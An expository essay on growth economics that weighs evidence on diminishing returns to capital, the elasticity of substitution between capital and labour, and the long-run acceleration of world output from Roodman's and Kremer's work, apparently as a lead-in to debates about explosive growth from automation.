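Fifty years after the saving rate rises from 24 to 30 per cent, output in the Solow economy is about 11 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. In the AK economy, it is more than two and a half times what it would otherwise have been. Even if the AK economy saved all its output, its growth would fall just short of explosive.

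A literal AK economy, with machines and no workers, seems absurd as a description of the twentieth century, but defenders of the model count skills as capital too. People can invest output in education as well as in equipment, and a country that adds skills and machines at the same rate need not run short of either. If the exponents on physical capital and skills sum to one, the two together behave like a single stock with constant returns.

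Both models are cases of a more general rule. Call an input accumulable if people can raise its quantity by investing output in it, and let m be the sum of the exponents on all such inputs. If people build them up in fixed proportions and everything else stays the same, the combined stock K grows at

sBK^(m−1) − δ

where B is a constant. When m is below one, a larger stock grows more slowly, and when m is exactly one its size makes no difference. When m is above one, a larger stock grows faster, so growth accelerates once investment exceeds wear. Machines with an exponent of a third and skills with another third reach only two thirds. To get past one, investment would have to build up something else as well, such as technology or a substitute for workers.

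An economy with m slightly below one is hard to tell from an AK economy, where m equals one. The extra growth from higher saving halves in 13 years if m is one third, but takes 87 years to halve if m is 0.9. A few decades of data could therefore distinguish an m of one third from an m of one, but could hardly distinguish 0.9 from one.

### Investment and growth since 1950

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) tested the AK model on the growth record of rich countries. He reasoned that if investment permanently raises growth, a lasting rise in investment should produce a lasting rise in growth, unless something else offsets it.

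American output per person has grown steadily. An economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to the data since 1880 and extended the line to 1987 would have overestimated output per person in 1987 by only about 5 per cent. Growth averaged 1.81 per cent a year before 1929 and 1.75 per cent after. As Jones noted, this also rules out an AK economy with steadily improving technology, because its growth would have accelerated.

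The averages are less precise than they look because yearly growth is erratic. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–87, his 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in growth ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. His later paper *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts American growth at 1.76 per cent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 per cent from 1929 to 2007. Growth rose by about half a point between those periods, which is small compared with what explosive growth would require.

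Investment, meanwhile, had changed a good deal. The table shows total investment and equipment investment as percentages of output in five of the 15 countries that Jones studied.

| Country | Total, 1950–54 | Total, 1985–88 | Equipment, 1950–54 | Equipment, 1985–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18.4 | 23.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Germany | 26.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Japan | 16.1 | 29.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
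| United Kingdom | 12.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| United States | 16.5 | 18.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

Growth did not rise with investment. Between 1950 and 1988, the growth rate fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points a year in Japan and 0.15 in Germany, and it showed no trend in Britain. In an AK economy with A equal to one third, Britain's extra investment would have raised growth by about 2.2 percentage points.

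Jones then estimated what happens after investment rises permanently by one percentage point of output. The effect on growth disappeared after about six years, or within eight when he allowed for growth affecting investment. By then output per person was 1.1 to 1.2 per cent higher. He calculated that the Solow model implies a gain of 1.3 per cent if a is a quarter and 2 per cent if it is a third, while in an AK economy the gain would keep growing for ever.

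The size of the gain fits Solow reasonably well, but the timing doesn't. Most of the estimated effect came in the first year, when growth rose by 0.8 points. In the Solow economy described above, one extra point of investment would add only about 0.1 points to first-year growth, since new machines are a small addition to the existing stock. The difference is probably because firms invest more in boom years, which Jones warned biases the first-year figure upwards. His estimates are therefore better evidence that investment has no lasting effect on growth than of the value of a.

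Jones thought it hard to name anything that could have offset the rise in investment. For Germany and Japan, an obvious candidate is the end of postwar catch-up. Both were rebuilding and copying American methods, and their growth would have slowed as they caught up, whatever they invested. The United States had no such catching up to do, but much of its investment replaced short-lived equipment, and the upward trend is much weaker after subtracting replacement. Britain is a cleaner case, but one country's growth is too erratic to settle the matter. The test is strongest when applied to many countries together, and higher investment did not lead to steadily faster growth in any of them.

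### McGrattan's defence

The economist Ellen McGrattan replied in *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998) that Jones had looked at too short a period. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, she found that periods of high investment roughly coincided with periods of high growth. She saw the decades in which investment rose and growth did not as short-lived departures from this pattern. She also compared a larger group of countries after the Second World War and found that those that invested more on average grew faster on average.

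McGrattan changed the model to explain the departures. In the version that Jones tested, government policy cannot affect how much capital firms use per unit of output or how much people work. If policy can affect these, investment and growth need not rise and fall together, even with constant returns. The changed model can account for the departures, but it is harder to refute, because a rise in investment without a rise in growth no longer counts against it.

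Her strongest point is that much of what firms and people invest in, such as skills and organisation, is hard to measure, so finding diminishing returns to machines does not establish diminishing returns to everything people can accumulate. *Capital Accumulation and Growth* also supports her. In yearly data for a large panel of countries, a rise in the investment share predicted faster growth of output per worker, both over a few years and in the long run.

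These correlations cannot be used to choose between the models, because causation may run from growth to investment. In the Solow economy, keeping capital at three times output requires saving 24 per cent of output when growth is 3 per cent, and 30 per cent when better technology raises growth to 5 per cent. The AK economy produces the same pairs of saving and growth rates, but there the higher saving causes the faster growth.

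A large rise in investment could separate them if it was not a response to faster growth. Governments in several countries have forced or encouraged such rises.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet planners, who could order investment whether or not it was profitable, raised it from 8 per cent of output in 1928 to over 20 per cent in the mid-1930s and 35 per cent by 1989. The growth rates in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) imply that between 1950 and 1985 capital grew about 15-fold, the workforce by about 60 per cent, and output just over fourfold. Output per unit of capital therefore fell by some 70 per cent. Output growth slowed from 5.7 per cent a year in the 1950s to 2.0 per cent in the early 1980s, when the capital stock was still growing by 6.3 per cent a year.

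If a is one third, the Solow equation implies that this much extra capital and labour would have raised output about 3.4-fold even without better technology. In an AK economy, output would have risen 15-fold. Actual Soviet growth was far closer to the Solow figure.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1970 that the Soviet slowdown came from unusually sharp diminishing returns, because Soviet machines were poor substitutes for workers. Easterly and Fischer (1995) reached the same conclusion in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, using data for 1950–87. They found that the marginal product of capital had fallen, while total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by measured capital and labour, had grown at a roughly constant rate. Capital had also grown faster than output in Japan and Korea, so accumulation alone could not explain why the Soviet Union did so much worse.

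Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error that substantially changed Easterly and Fischer's results. According to Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, their equation had made the level of technology jump between decades. Correcting it doubled the estimated ease of replacing workers with machines, and estimated technical progress then slowed steadily from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but still found, with a modified equation, that machines were a poor substitute for workers. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, reports that Beare himself thought the data too poor to support almost any conclusion about substitution.

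Allen blames the Soviet slowdown on bad investment instead. From the 1960s, planners spent money on refitting old factories and replacing exhausted mines and oil fields with new ones in Siberia. Between 1975 and 1985, capital in the iron and steel industry grew by 55 per cent and employment by 9 per cent, but output grew by only 10 per cent. Allen's best evidence is the comparison with Japan, which raised its investment share from 17 to 38 per cent between 1950 and 1989. Japanese output per person rose from two thirds of the Soviet level to two and a half times that level. If accumulation alone had slowed Soviet growth, it should have done much the same in Japan.

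Allen also gives figures that support Weitzman's explanation. The share of first-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985, and a planning official reported that a tenth or more of new capital stood idle for lack of workers. *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth* (2024) combines the two explanations. It traces the slowdown to falling output per unit of capital, chiefly in buildings, and suggests that labour shortages and poor investment policy together left many buildings unfinished. A factory without workers is a bad investment because of diminishing returns, so the two explanations are less opposed than they seem.

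### East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are often cited as successes of rapid capital accumulation. *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) measured how much of their growth came from adding inputs. Singapore's investment rose from 11 per cent of output in 1960 to 47 per cent in 1984, and South Korea's rose from about 5 per cent in the early 1950s to nearly 40 per cent by 1991.

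Young used growth accounting. He multiplied the growth of capital by capital's share of income, did the same for labour after adjusting it for education and hours, and subtracted both from the growth of output. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity. The figures below are yearly percentages for 1966–90 (1966–91 for Hong Kong) and exclude farming for South Korea and Taiwan.

| Economy | Output | Capital | Labour | Total factor productivity |
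|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Productivity growth was respectable by international standards except in Singapore, but it was not extraordinary anywhere. Inputs did grow extraordinarily fast, as more women took paid jobs, workers stayed longer in school, and many people moved from farms to factories. Young regarded these as one-off gains, since a country can't keep doubling the share of its people who work.

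Singapore shows the clearest sign of diminishing returns. Over 24 years its capital grew about 16-fold while its output grew nearly eightfold, so output per unit of capital fell by about half. Growth slowed from 12.5 per cent a year in the late 1960s to 6.8 per cent in the 1980s, even though investment rose to a far larger share of output.

Growth accounting cannot test for diminishing returns, because it assumes them. Young took capital's exponent from its share of income, but the true exponent is higher if capital also benefits people who do not own it. His capital figures were also uncertain, since he estimated some of Singapore's early investment from cement imports. He did not observe returns directly, either. If capital's share of income was stable while output per unit of capital halved, the return before depreciation should have halved too. If it did not, the accounts overstate how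 much capital Singapore built.

Capital is also hard to separate from technology when new machines contain new technology. Park and Lau (2015) describe a rival school that credits Asian growth to policies that helped firms absorb foreign methods. On this view, the investment was necessary, but it was profitable because firms were learning at the same time, and returns would have fallen sooner without that learning.

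### China

China's official accounts show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In the 2000s China invested roughly 40 per cent of its output and grew by about 10 per cent a year. In the 2010s it invested close to 45 per cent and grew by between 7 and 8 per cent a year. For every 100 yuan invested, yearly output rose by about 26 yuan in the 2000s and about 17 yuan in the 2010s.

This ratio is a crude substitute for the return on capital because it attributes all growth to investment, including growth from new workers and better technology. Diminishing returns would lower it, but so would the end of growth in the working-age population, the narrowing gap with foreign technology, and local governments' spending on roads and flats that few people use. A larger stock of capital also needs more investment to replace what wears out. The Solow model predicts the fall in the ratio, but the fall doesn't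 show how much of the slowdown came from capital growing faster than labour.

### Capital that needs workers

Each of these cases has a rival explanation, but the explanations differ by country. Siberian mines cannot explain the pattern in Singapore, and post-war rebuilding cannot explain it in Britain. Diminishing returns would explain every case, and without them the same pattern would require a series of coincidences. The evidence is good enough to reject an exponent of one for buildings and equipment alone, but too rough to show whether the exponent is a third or, say, a half.

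Soviet planners did not depend on patient savers and could reinvest on a scale that no private owner could match, but the Soviet growth rate still fell. This is enough to refute the inference from one investor's returns to the growth of the whole economy, at least for capital that people have to operate. Where people have to operate the capital, more saving, or a larger share of income for people who save, would therefore not cause explosive growth.

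The exponent on capital is less certain when capital includes skills. Until now most skills have existed only in people, who take about twenty years to raise and train and can each work only one shift at a time. If machines could have filled the empty jobs in another Soviet factory, the output it added would have depended on how well capital replaces labour.

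## What the capital share says about replacing labour with machines

The capital share, which national accounts track over time, measures how fast returns to capital diminish. A competitive firm rents machines until the last one adds only as much to output as it costs. Each unit of capital therefore earns its marginal product, so capital's total income is its marginal product times the number of units. In the Solow economy with output of 100 and capital of 300, owners of capital receive 33, or 0.11 per unit. One per cent more capital is 3 more units, which add 0.33 to output, a rise of 0.33 per cent. The capital share thus equals the percentage rise in output from one per cent more capital.

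Without diminishing returns, one per cent more capital would raise output by one per cent, and capital's share of income would be 100 per cent. Trammell estimates that this share has historically been 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries. The latest American figures are slightly higher on some measures, but still below half.

### Profits and land

Market power makes capital's measured share of income overstate how much output responds to capital. Suppose that out of an output of 100, workers receive 60, the use of machines costs 28, and the remaining 12 is pure profit, which firms earn by charging more than their costs. Accountants who assign everything except wages to capital will report a capital share of 40 per cent. But under constant returns to scale, the elasticity of output with respect to capital equals capital's share of costs, which is 28/88, or about 32 per cent.

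Vollrath (2024), in *The Elasticity of Aggregate Output with Respect to Capital and Labor*, made this correction for the United States, letting markups differ between industries. One per cent more capital raised output by 0.19 to 0.32 per cent in 1948–1995 and by 0.24 to 0.37 per cent in 1996–2018. The ranges are wide because nobody directly observes what capital costs the firms that own it, and different assumptions about that cost change how much of their income counts as pure profit.

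The capital share also overstates the income from things that people can accumulate, because it usually includes land rent, which landowners cannot reinvest in making more land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 per cent, though Trammell notes elsewhere that it is much higher with urban land included.

Both corrections imply that returns diminish faster than the raw share suggests. Benefits to people who do not own the capital would make returns diminish more slowly, but these benefits would have to triple the effect of capital on output to eliminate diminishing returns.

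### How the share changes as capital accumulates

The capital share measures the effect on output of adding one per cent more capital. The share may change as the capital stock doubles or grows tenfold, so it cannot by itself show the effect of such large increases. How the share changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 5 per cent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, σ is 2. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

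The standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the table, capital, labour and output all start at 1 and a is one third, so the capital share starts at 33 per cent. Capital then grows while labour and technology stay the same.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Capital share | Output, σ = 1 | Capital share | Output, σ = 2 | Capital share |
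|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 20% | 1.26 | 33% | 1.30 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 5% | 2.15 | 33% | 2.96 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 4.64 | 33% | 16.0 | 83% |

With σ at 0.5, doubling capital cuts its marginal product by 64 per cent, so owners' total income falls from 0.33 to 0.24, while wages rise by 44 per cent. No amount of capital can push output above 1.5, because labour is the bottleneck. With σ at 2, the same doubling cuts the marginal product by only 20 per cent, so owners' income rises to 0.54. Wages still rise, by 14 per cent.

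Capital accumulation is therefore self-limiting in the first economy, while in the second the capital share rises as the capital stock grows. Returns to capital diminish in both economies, but more and more slowly in the second.

### Piketty's case for easy substitution

Piketty expected slower growth to raise the ratio of capital to income. He argued that the return on capital would fall proportionally less than the ratio rose, so owners of capital would take a growing share of income. This requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, and he put it between 1.3 and 1.6.

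His evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than they had before or have now. If capital and labour were gross complements, capital's share of income should have risen when capital was scarce. It dipped instead, as we would expect if the two are substitutes.

Two countries' experience over a few decades could have several other explanations. Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, notes that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. Rent control, for example, reduces both landlords' income and the sale price of their buildings. The capital share and the measured ratio of capital to output would then fall together, even though no firm had replaced a worker with a machine. Consumers may also have shifted their spending towards industries that use less capital.

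Or the wars may have left countries with less capital than their workers could readily use. For example, the technology of the day might let each worker use up to ten machines, while an eleventh would be worthless. If bombing left only six machines per worker, the country could add four more per worker without lowering the return on any of them. An economist who looked only at the rebuilding would conclude that returns to capital hardly diminish.

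Matthew Rognlie, then a graduate student at MIT, made the most damaging reply. According to Trammell, he found that capital and its share moved in opposite directions in both countries once he accounted properly for depreciation, adjusted for the changing price of capital goods, and excluded housing. Housing hardly belongs in this test, because a house provides shelter with almost no labour, and a rise in rents is not evidence about whether machines can replace workers.

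Piketty measured income net of depreciation, while most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour use gross output. The net elasticity is lower because the net return falls proportionally more than the gross return as capital accumulates. In the Solow economy, where the gross return is 11.1 per cent and the net return is 6.1 per cent, a gross elasticity of 1 corresponds to a net elasticity of only 0.65. The gross elasticity would have to be above about 1.5 for capital's share of net income to rise as capital accumulates.

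The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith questioned whether capital would accumulate. Piketty assumed that people save a fixed share of income after replacing worn-out capital. The Solow economy saves 24 per cent of output and uses 15 points of that to replace worn-out capital, which leaves net saving of 9 points, or 10.6 per cent of net income. If that rate stays fixed while growth falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent, the ratio of capital to net income doubles from 3.5 to 7.1. If growth stops, the ratio rises forever, because people keep adding about a tenth of their income to capital while their income stays the same.

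Krusell and Smith thought this implausible. If gross saving is instead fixed at 24 per cent of output, the ratio rises only to 4.5 when growth halves, and to no more than 6.3 when growth falls to zero. They argued that actual saving behaviour fits this assumption better. Even with easy substitution, the capital share would then rise only modestly when growth slows.

Piketty had support from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who used prices rather than quantities of capital. Computers and other investment goods had become much cheaper relative to consumer goods since about 1980, and workers' share of income fell more in countries where this relative price fell faster. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.25, and attributed roughly half of the worldwide fall in the labour share to cheaper investment goods. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short later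 argued that omitted variables had biased this estimate upwards, and found in similar data that capital and labour were complements.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour can differ, even with the same kind of data, because economists make different assumptions about technology. In the United States, private firms' capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages relative to the cost of capital grew by 0.9 per cent a year. If technology had favoured neither input, the elasticity would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But an elasticity of 0.5 also fits if technology raised the productivity of labour 2.5 per cent a year faster than that of capital. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that such data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations without a further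 assumption.

One way around the problem is to compare factories that use similar technology but pay different wages. In *The micro elasticity of substitution and non-neutral technology*, Raval (2019) used differences in local wages across American manufacturing plants to estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5. Plants that paid higher wages used more capital per worker, but not enough to raise capital's share of their costs.

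The whole economy can substitute machines for labour more easily than any single plant can. When wages rise, goods from labour-intensive plants become more expensive, and customers switch to goods from plants with more machines. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that plants with no ability to substitute can together behave like an economy with an elasticity of one. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, therefore calculated the aggregate elasticity from plant data by adding the effect of customers' switching. The more plants differ in how much capital they use, the more weight switching gets. For example, with a plant elasticity of 0.4, a customer elasticity of 3 and a 10 per cent weight on switching, the aggregate elasticity is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66.

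Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has fallen slightly since 1970. They concluded that faster accumulation of capital could not have caused the fall in manufacturing workers' share of income. This contradicts Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation in the sector where one would most expect machines to replace people.

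Two reviews of the wider literature also favour an elasticity below one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) collects 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The mean for the aggregate economy is 0.54, and the plausible range is 0.45 to 0.87 after correcting for methods known to give biased results.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, gathered 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The mean was 0.9, close to the value of one that growth models often assume. They argue that this mean is much too high, partly because of publication bias. Less precise studies report systematically higher elasticities, whereas without bias they should miss the true value equally often in both directions. This is probably because a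 negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers who get one from noisy data try another method, but they may well publish an estimate that is too high by the same amount.

Correcting for publication bias alone lowers the mean to about 0.5. The review reaches 0.3 by also adjusting for studies that rely on differences between countries and studies that ignore how the cost of capital affects firms' demand for it. The first of these adjustments counts against Karabarbounis and Neiman's design in particular. The 0.3 figure is less secure than the conclusion that the elasticity is below one, because it depends on which methods the reviewers consider best practice. About three-quarters of the uncorrected estimates were already below one.

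Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, found an elasticity of substitution of about one half in data for 61 American industries from 1987 to 2021. He separated the effects of substitution from those of technology by assuming that unexpected changes in the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, an assumption he calls "heroic". His models that forced the elasticity above one fitted the data less well.

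The same paper contains the best argument for a high elasticity. American productivity has grown so slowly since 1987 that, unless σ is above 1.38, the productivity of either capital or labour must have fallen. With σ at 0.5, capital's productivity falls by about 0.9 per cent a year. It seems odd that machines would have become less productive during the computer age. Errors in official statistics could explain this only if productivity had really grown at between two and four times the recorded rate.

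Young suggests that automation explains the puzzle. When machines take over new tasks, firms spread a given amount of capital across more tasks, so each unit appears to produce less even if every machine is improving. Workers meanwhile concentrate on fewer tasks and appear more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find the same pattern for American private business from 1950 to 2023, with capital's measured productivity falling by 1.2 per cent a year and labour's rising by 2.4 per cent. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a low elasticity fits the American record only if automation has had a large effect.

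### Software and robots

All these estimates combine very different things into one stock of capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that we can learn little about AI from the resulting elasticity, because a warehouse and a language model may affect jobs differently.

Studies that separate types of capital find large differences in how easily they substitute for labour. Aum and Shin, in *Is Software Eating the World*, used data on Korean firms and found an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found that in a panel of European countries, information technology and intellectual property together were gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital was a gross complement. The elasticity between labour and capital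 as a whole was below one but rising.

The highest estimate comes from firms that were already automating. Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,618 Chinese manufacturers and compared firms whose automation subsidies differed because of their location and industry. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 3.8 between labour and automation equipment. This figure cannot be applied to capital in general, because firms buy automation equipment to replace workers, so it should replace them more easily than other capital does.

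Computers provide a check on these results. If they were easy substitutes for everything else in production, their share of income should have risen sharply as computing power grew. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income paid to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, which is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below one. This evidence compares computers with all other inputs, including software, so it does not refute the finding that software replaces labour, but it does show that a type of capital can multiply enormously without coming to receive most of the economy's income.

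### Steady growth as evidence

Trammell and Patel also test Piketty's assumption against the growth record. They argue that if labour had not been a bottleneck, capital accumulation could have sustained growth on its own. Better technology would then have made capital reproduce itself faster, so each advance could have raised the growth rate permanently, whereas in the Solow model a single advance raises only the level of output. Frontier economies have grown at a roughly steady rate, so labour must have been a bottleneck.

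The inference works well against an economy that needs no workers, and Charles Jones had already used it to rule out an AK economy with steadily improving technology. It works less well against a moderate degree of substitution, such as Piketty's. Capital can sustain growth by itself only if its marginal product stays high enough as capital becomes abundant. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that an elasticity of substitution above one does not guarantee this. The marginal product never falls to zero, but it may still fall below the depreciation rate. Faster progress can also raise the depreciation rate by making machines obsolete sooner.

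Under the CES formula, output per unit of capital falls towards a floor of a^(σ/(σ−1)) times its starting value as capital grows without limit. In the Solow economy, with a at one third and output per unit of capital starting at 0.33, an elasticity of 2 puts the floor at 3.7 per cent a year. Capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, so capital alone could not sustain growth even if people saved everything they produced. At Karabarbounis and Neiman's elasticity of 1.25, the floor is close to 0.1 per cent. The floor exceeds 5 per cent only if the elasticity is above about 2.4, far more than Piketty claimed. An economy with an elasticity of 1.5 could therefore have grown steadily for a very long time because its workers became better trained and better organised.

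Trammell and Patel could answer that inventors have mostly concentrated on saving labour, and would not have done so in such an economy. If there are a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1 per cent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better.

This is a good argument, but the aggregate evidence for it is partly circular, because whether the American data show progress in labour or in capital depends on the elasticity of substitution one assumes. At an elasticity of 0.5, labour's productivity grew by 1.6 per cent a year from 1987 to 2021 and capital's fell. At 1.5, capital's productivity grew by about 1.0 per cent a year and labour's by 0.3 per cent. Even at 1.5, explosive growth would have been slow to arrive, because the floor under capital's product would start at about 1.2 per cent, double every 70 years, and take some 140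 years to reach the depreciation rate.

Steady growth is thus strong evidence that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, but it is only weak evidence about whether the elasticity of substitution was slightly above or below one. The direct estimates are better evidence that it was below one.

Nor does steady growth require that machines replaced few workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can replace a worker completely within a task, but the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. Machines improve at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Total output still depends on the slowest tasks, so growth continues only because machines keep taking over more of them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, almost all American productivity growth since then would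 have disappeared. (Their measure of which tasks were automated comes from asking ChatGPT, and they warn that the numbers may change.)

In their model, an elasticity of 0.5 applies when the list of automated tasks is fixed. When firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than that estimate implies.

Trammell suggests another reason growth might stay steady. New products may need a lot of labour at first, and people may shift their spending towards them as older products become automated and cheap. Labour would then remain a bottleneck even though each product is eventually automated. He thinks this process, which he calls "flying geese", could slow or even block the acceleration that capital-driven growth would otherwise bring, but probably not forever.

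## The acceleration of world output over ten thousand years

Steady growth is a recent pattern. Ten thousand years ago, world output took thousands of years to double, and its latest doubling took about twenty years. This acceleration is the best historical evidence for predictions of explosive growth, because it shows that the growth rate can rise enormously.

### World output since 10,000 BCE

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) compiles a series for world output that goes back a million years. The table gives his figures for output at the start of each period, in 1990 dollars, and the growth rates they imply.

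| Period | Population at start (millions) | Output at start ($ billion) | Output growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 1.6 | 0.005 | 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1,200 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 22 | 0.13 | 550 |
| 1–1000 | 168 | 78 | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 120 | 0.17 | 420 |
| 1500–1820 | 438 | 274 | 0.31 | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 1,042 | 741 | 0.84 | 82 |
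| 1870–1913 | 1,276 | 1,128 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1,793 | 2,767 | 1.8 | 39 |
| 1950–2019 | 2,528 | 5,318 | 3.9 | 18 |

Until 1700 the world economy grew mainly because the population grew. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, output rose about 250-fold, while population rose 150-fold and income per person rose from $400 to only about $660. Output grew faster in the last thousand years BCE than in the next thousand, so the growth rate did not rise smoothly.

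Much of the early data is guesswork. The $400 for 10,000 BCE is an assumed subsistence income. For later dates, Roodman used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so his data show income falling after the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose.

Population figures are only slightly better. Roodman cites error margins of 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for the year 1, 25 per cent for 1700 and 1 per cent for 2000. Published estimates seldom differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because later authors copied or adjusted earlier estimates. If 2 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE rather than 4 million, the growth rate for the next 5,000 years would be four times as high. No plausible error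 could remove the difference between growth of about 0.1 per cent a year under farming and 2 to 4 per cent a year since 1870, but errors of this size could easily create a false acceleration within the farming era or hide a real one.

The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has since improved the data for individual countries. Its latest release includes new estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's announcement, *The Maddison Project* (2024), there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that. The database measures income per person, so this is consistent with Roodman's series, in which the world average grew by only about 0.02 per cent a year between the years 1 and 1820.

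Even in the new release, the estimates for the earliest dates are based on little evidence. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* lists a single article about the Roman economy as the source of the year 1 estimates for France, Spain, Egypt, Britain and several other countries. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, also discuss how estimates of historical incomes depend on which year's prices economists use to compare countries.

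### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration. He built on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee and on an older remark by Simon Kuznets that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. A simple version of the argument needs three assumptions.

Start with a farming economy in which the amount of land is fixed:

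Y = A P^a

Here Y is output, P is population and A is technology. The exponent a is below one because each extra farmer on the same land adds less output than the one before.

Next, assume that population grows until output per person falls to a subsistence level, y. This is the mechanism that Thomas Malthus described. Setting Y/P equal to y gives

P = (A/y)^(1/(1−a))

If a is two thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually supports about 3 per cent more people at the same income per person.

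Finally, assume that each person has the same small chance of discovering something useful, and that everyone else can copy it. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, or cP, where c is a constant. Combining the three assumptions gives

growth of P = cP / (1 − a)

Output grows at the same rate as population because income per person is constant. Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate, so growth follows the singular equation dX/dt = kX^p, with p = 2.

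Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose technology grows at the rate cP/A^h, where a higher h means that each advance slows the next one more. The growth rate of population is then proportional to P^B, where B = 1 − h(1 − a). If a is two thirds and h is 1, B is also two thirds. A doubling of population then raises its growth rate by about 59 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when h is 0. Population in the equation still reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does for any B above zero.

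Kremer used estimates of world population going back a million years to test whether the growth rate between one date and the next depended on the population at the start of the interval. Roodman reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11, a little above the value of 1 in the simplest model.

This test cannot show that population caused the acceleration, because anything else that rose over the same period, such as trade or literacy, would also have correlated with faster growth. Kremer's comparison of five regions that developed in isolation is more informative. According to Davidson, the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But good land could have produced both a large early population and later advances. Davidson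 notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia.

### Dates for infinity

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

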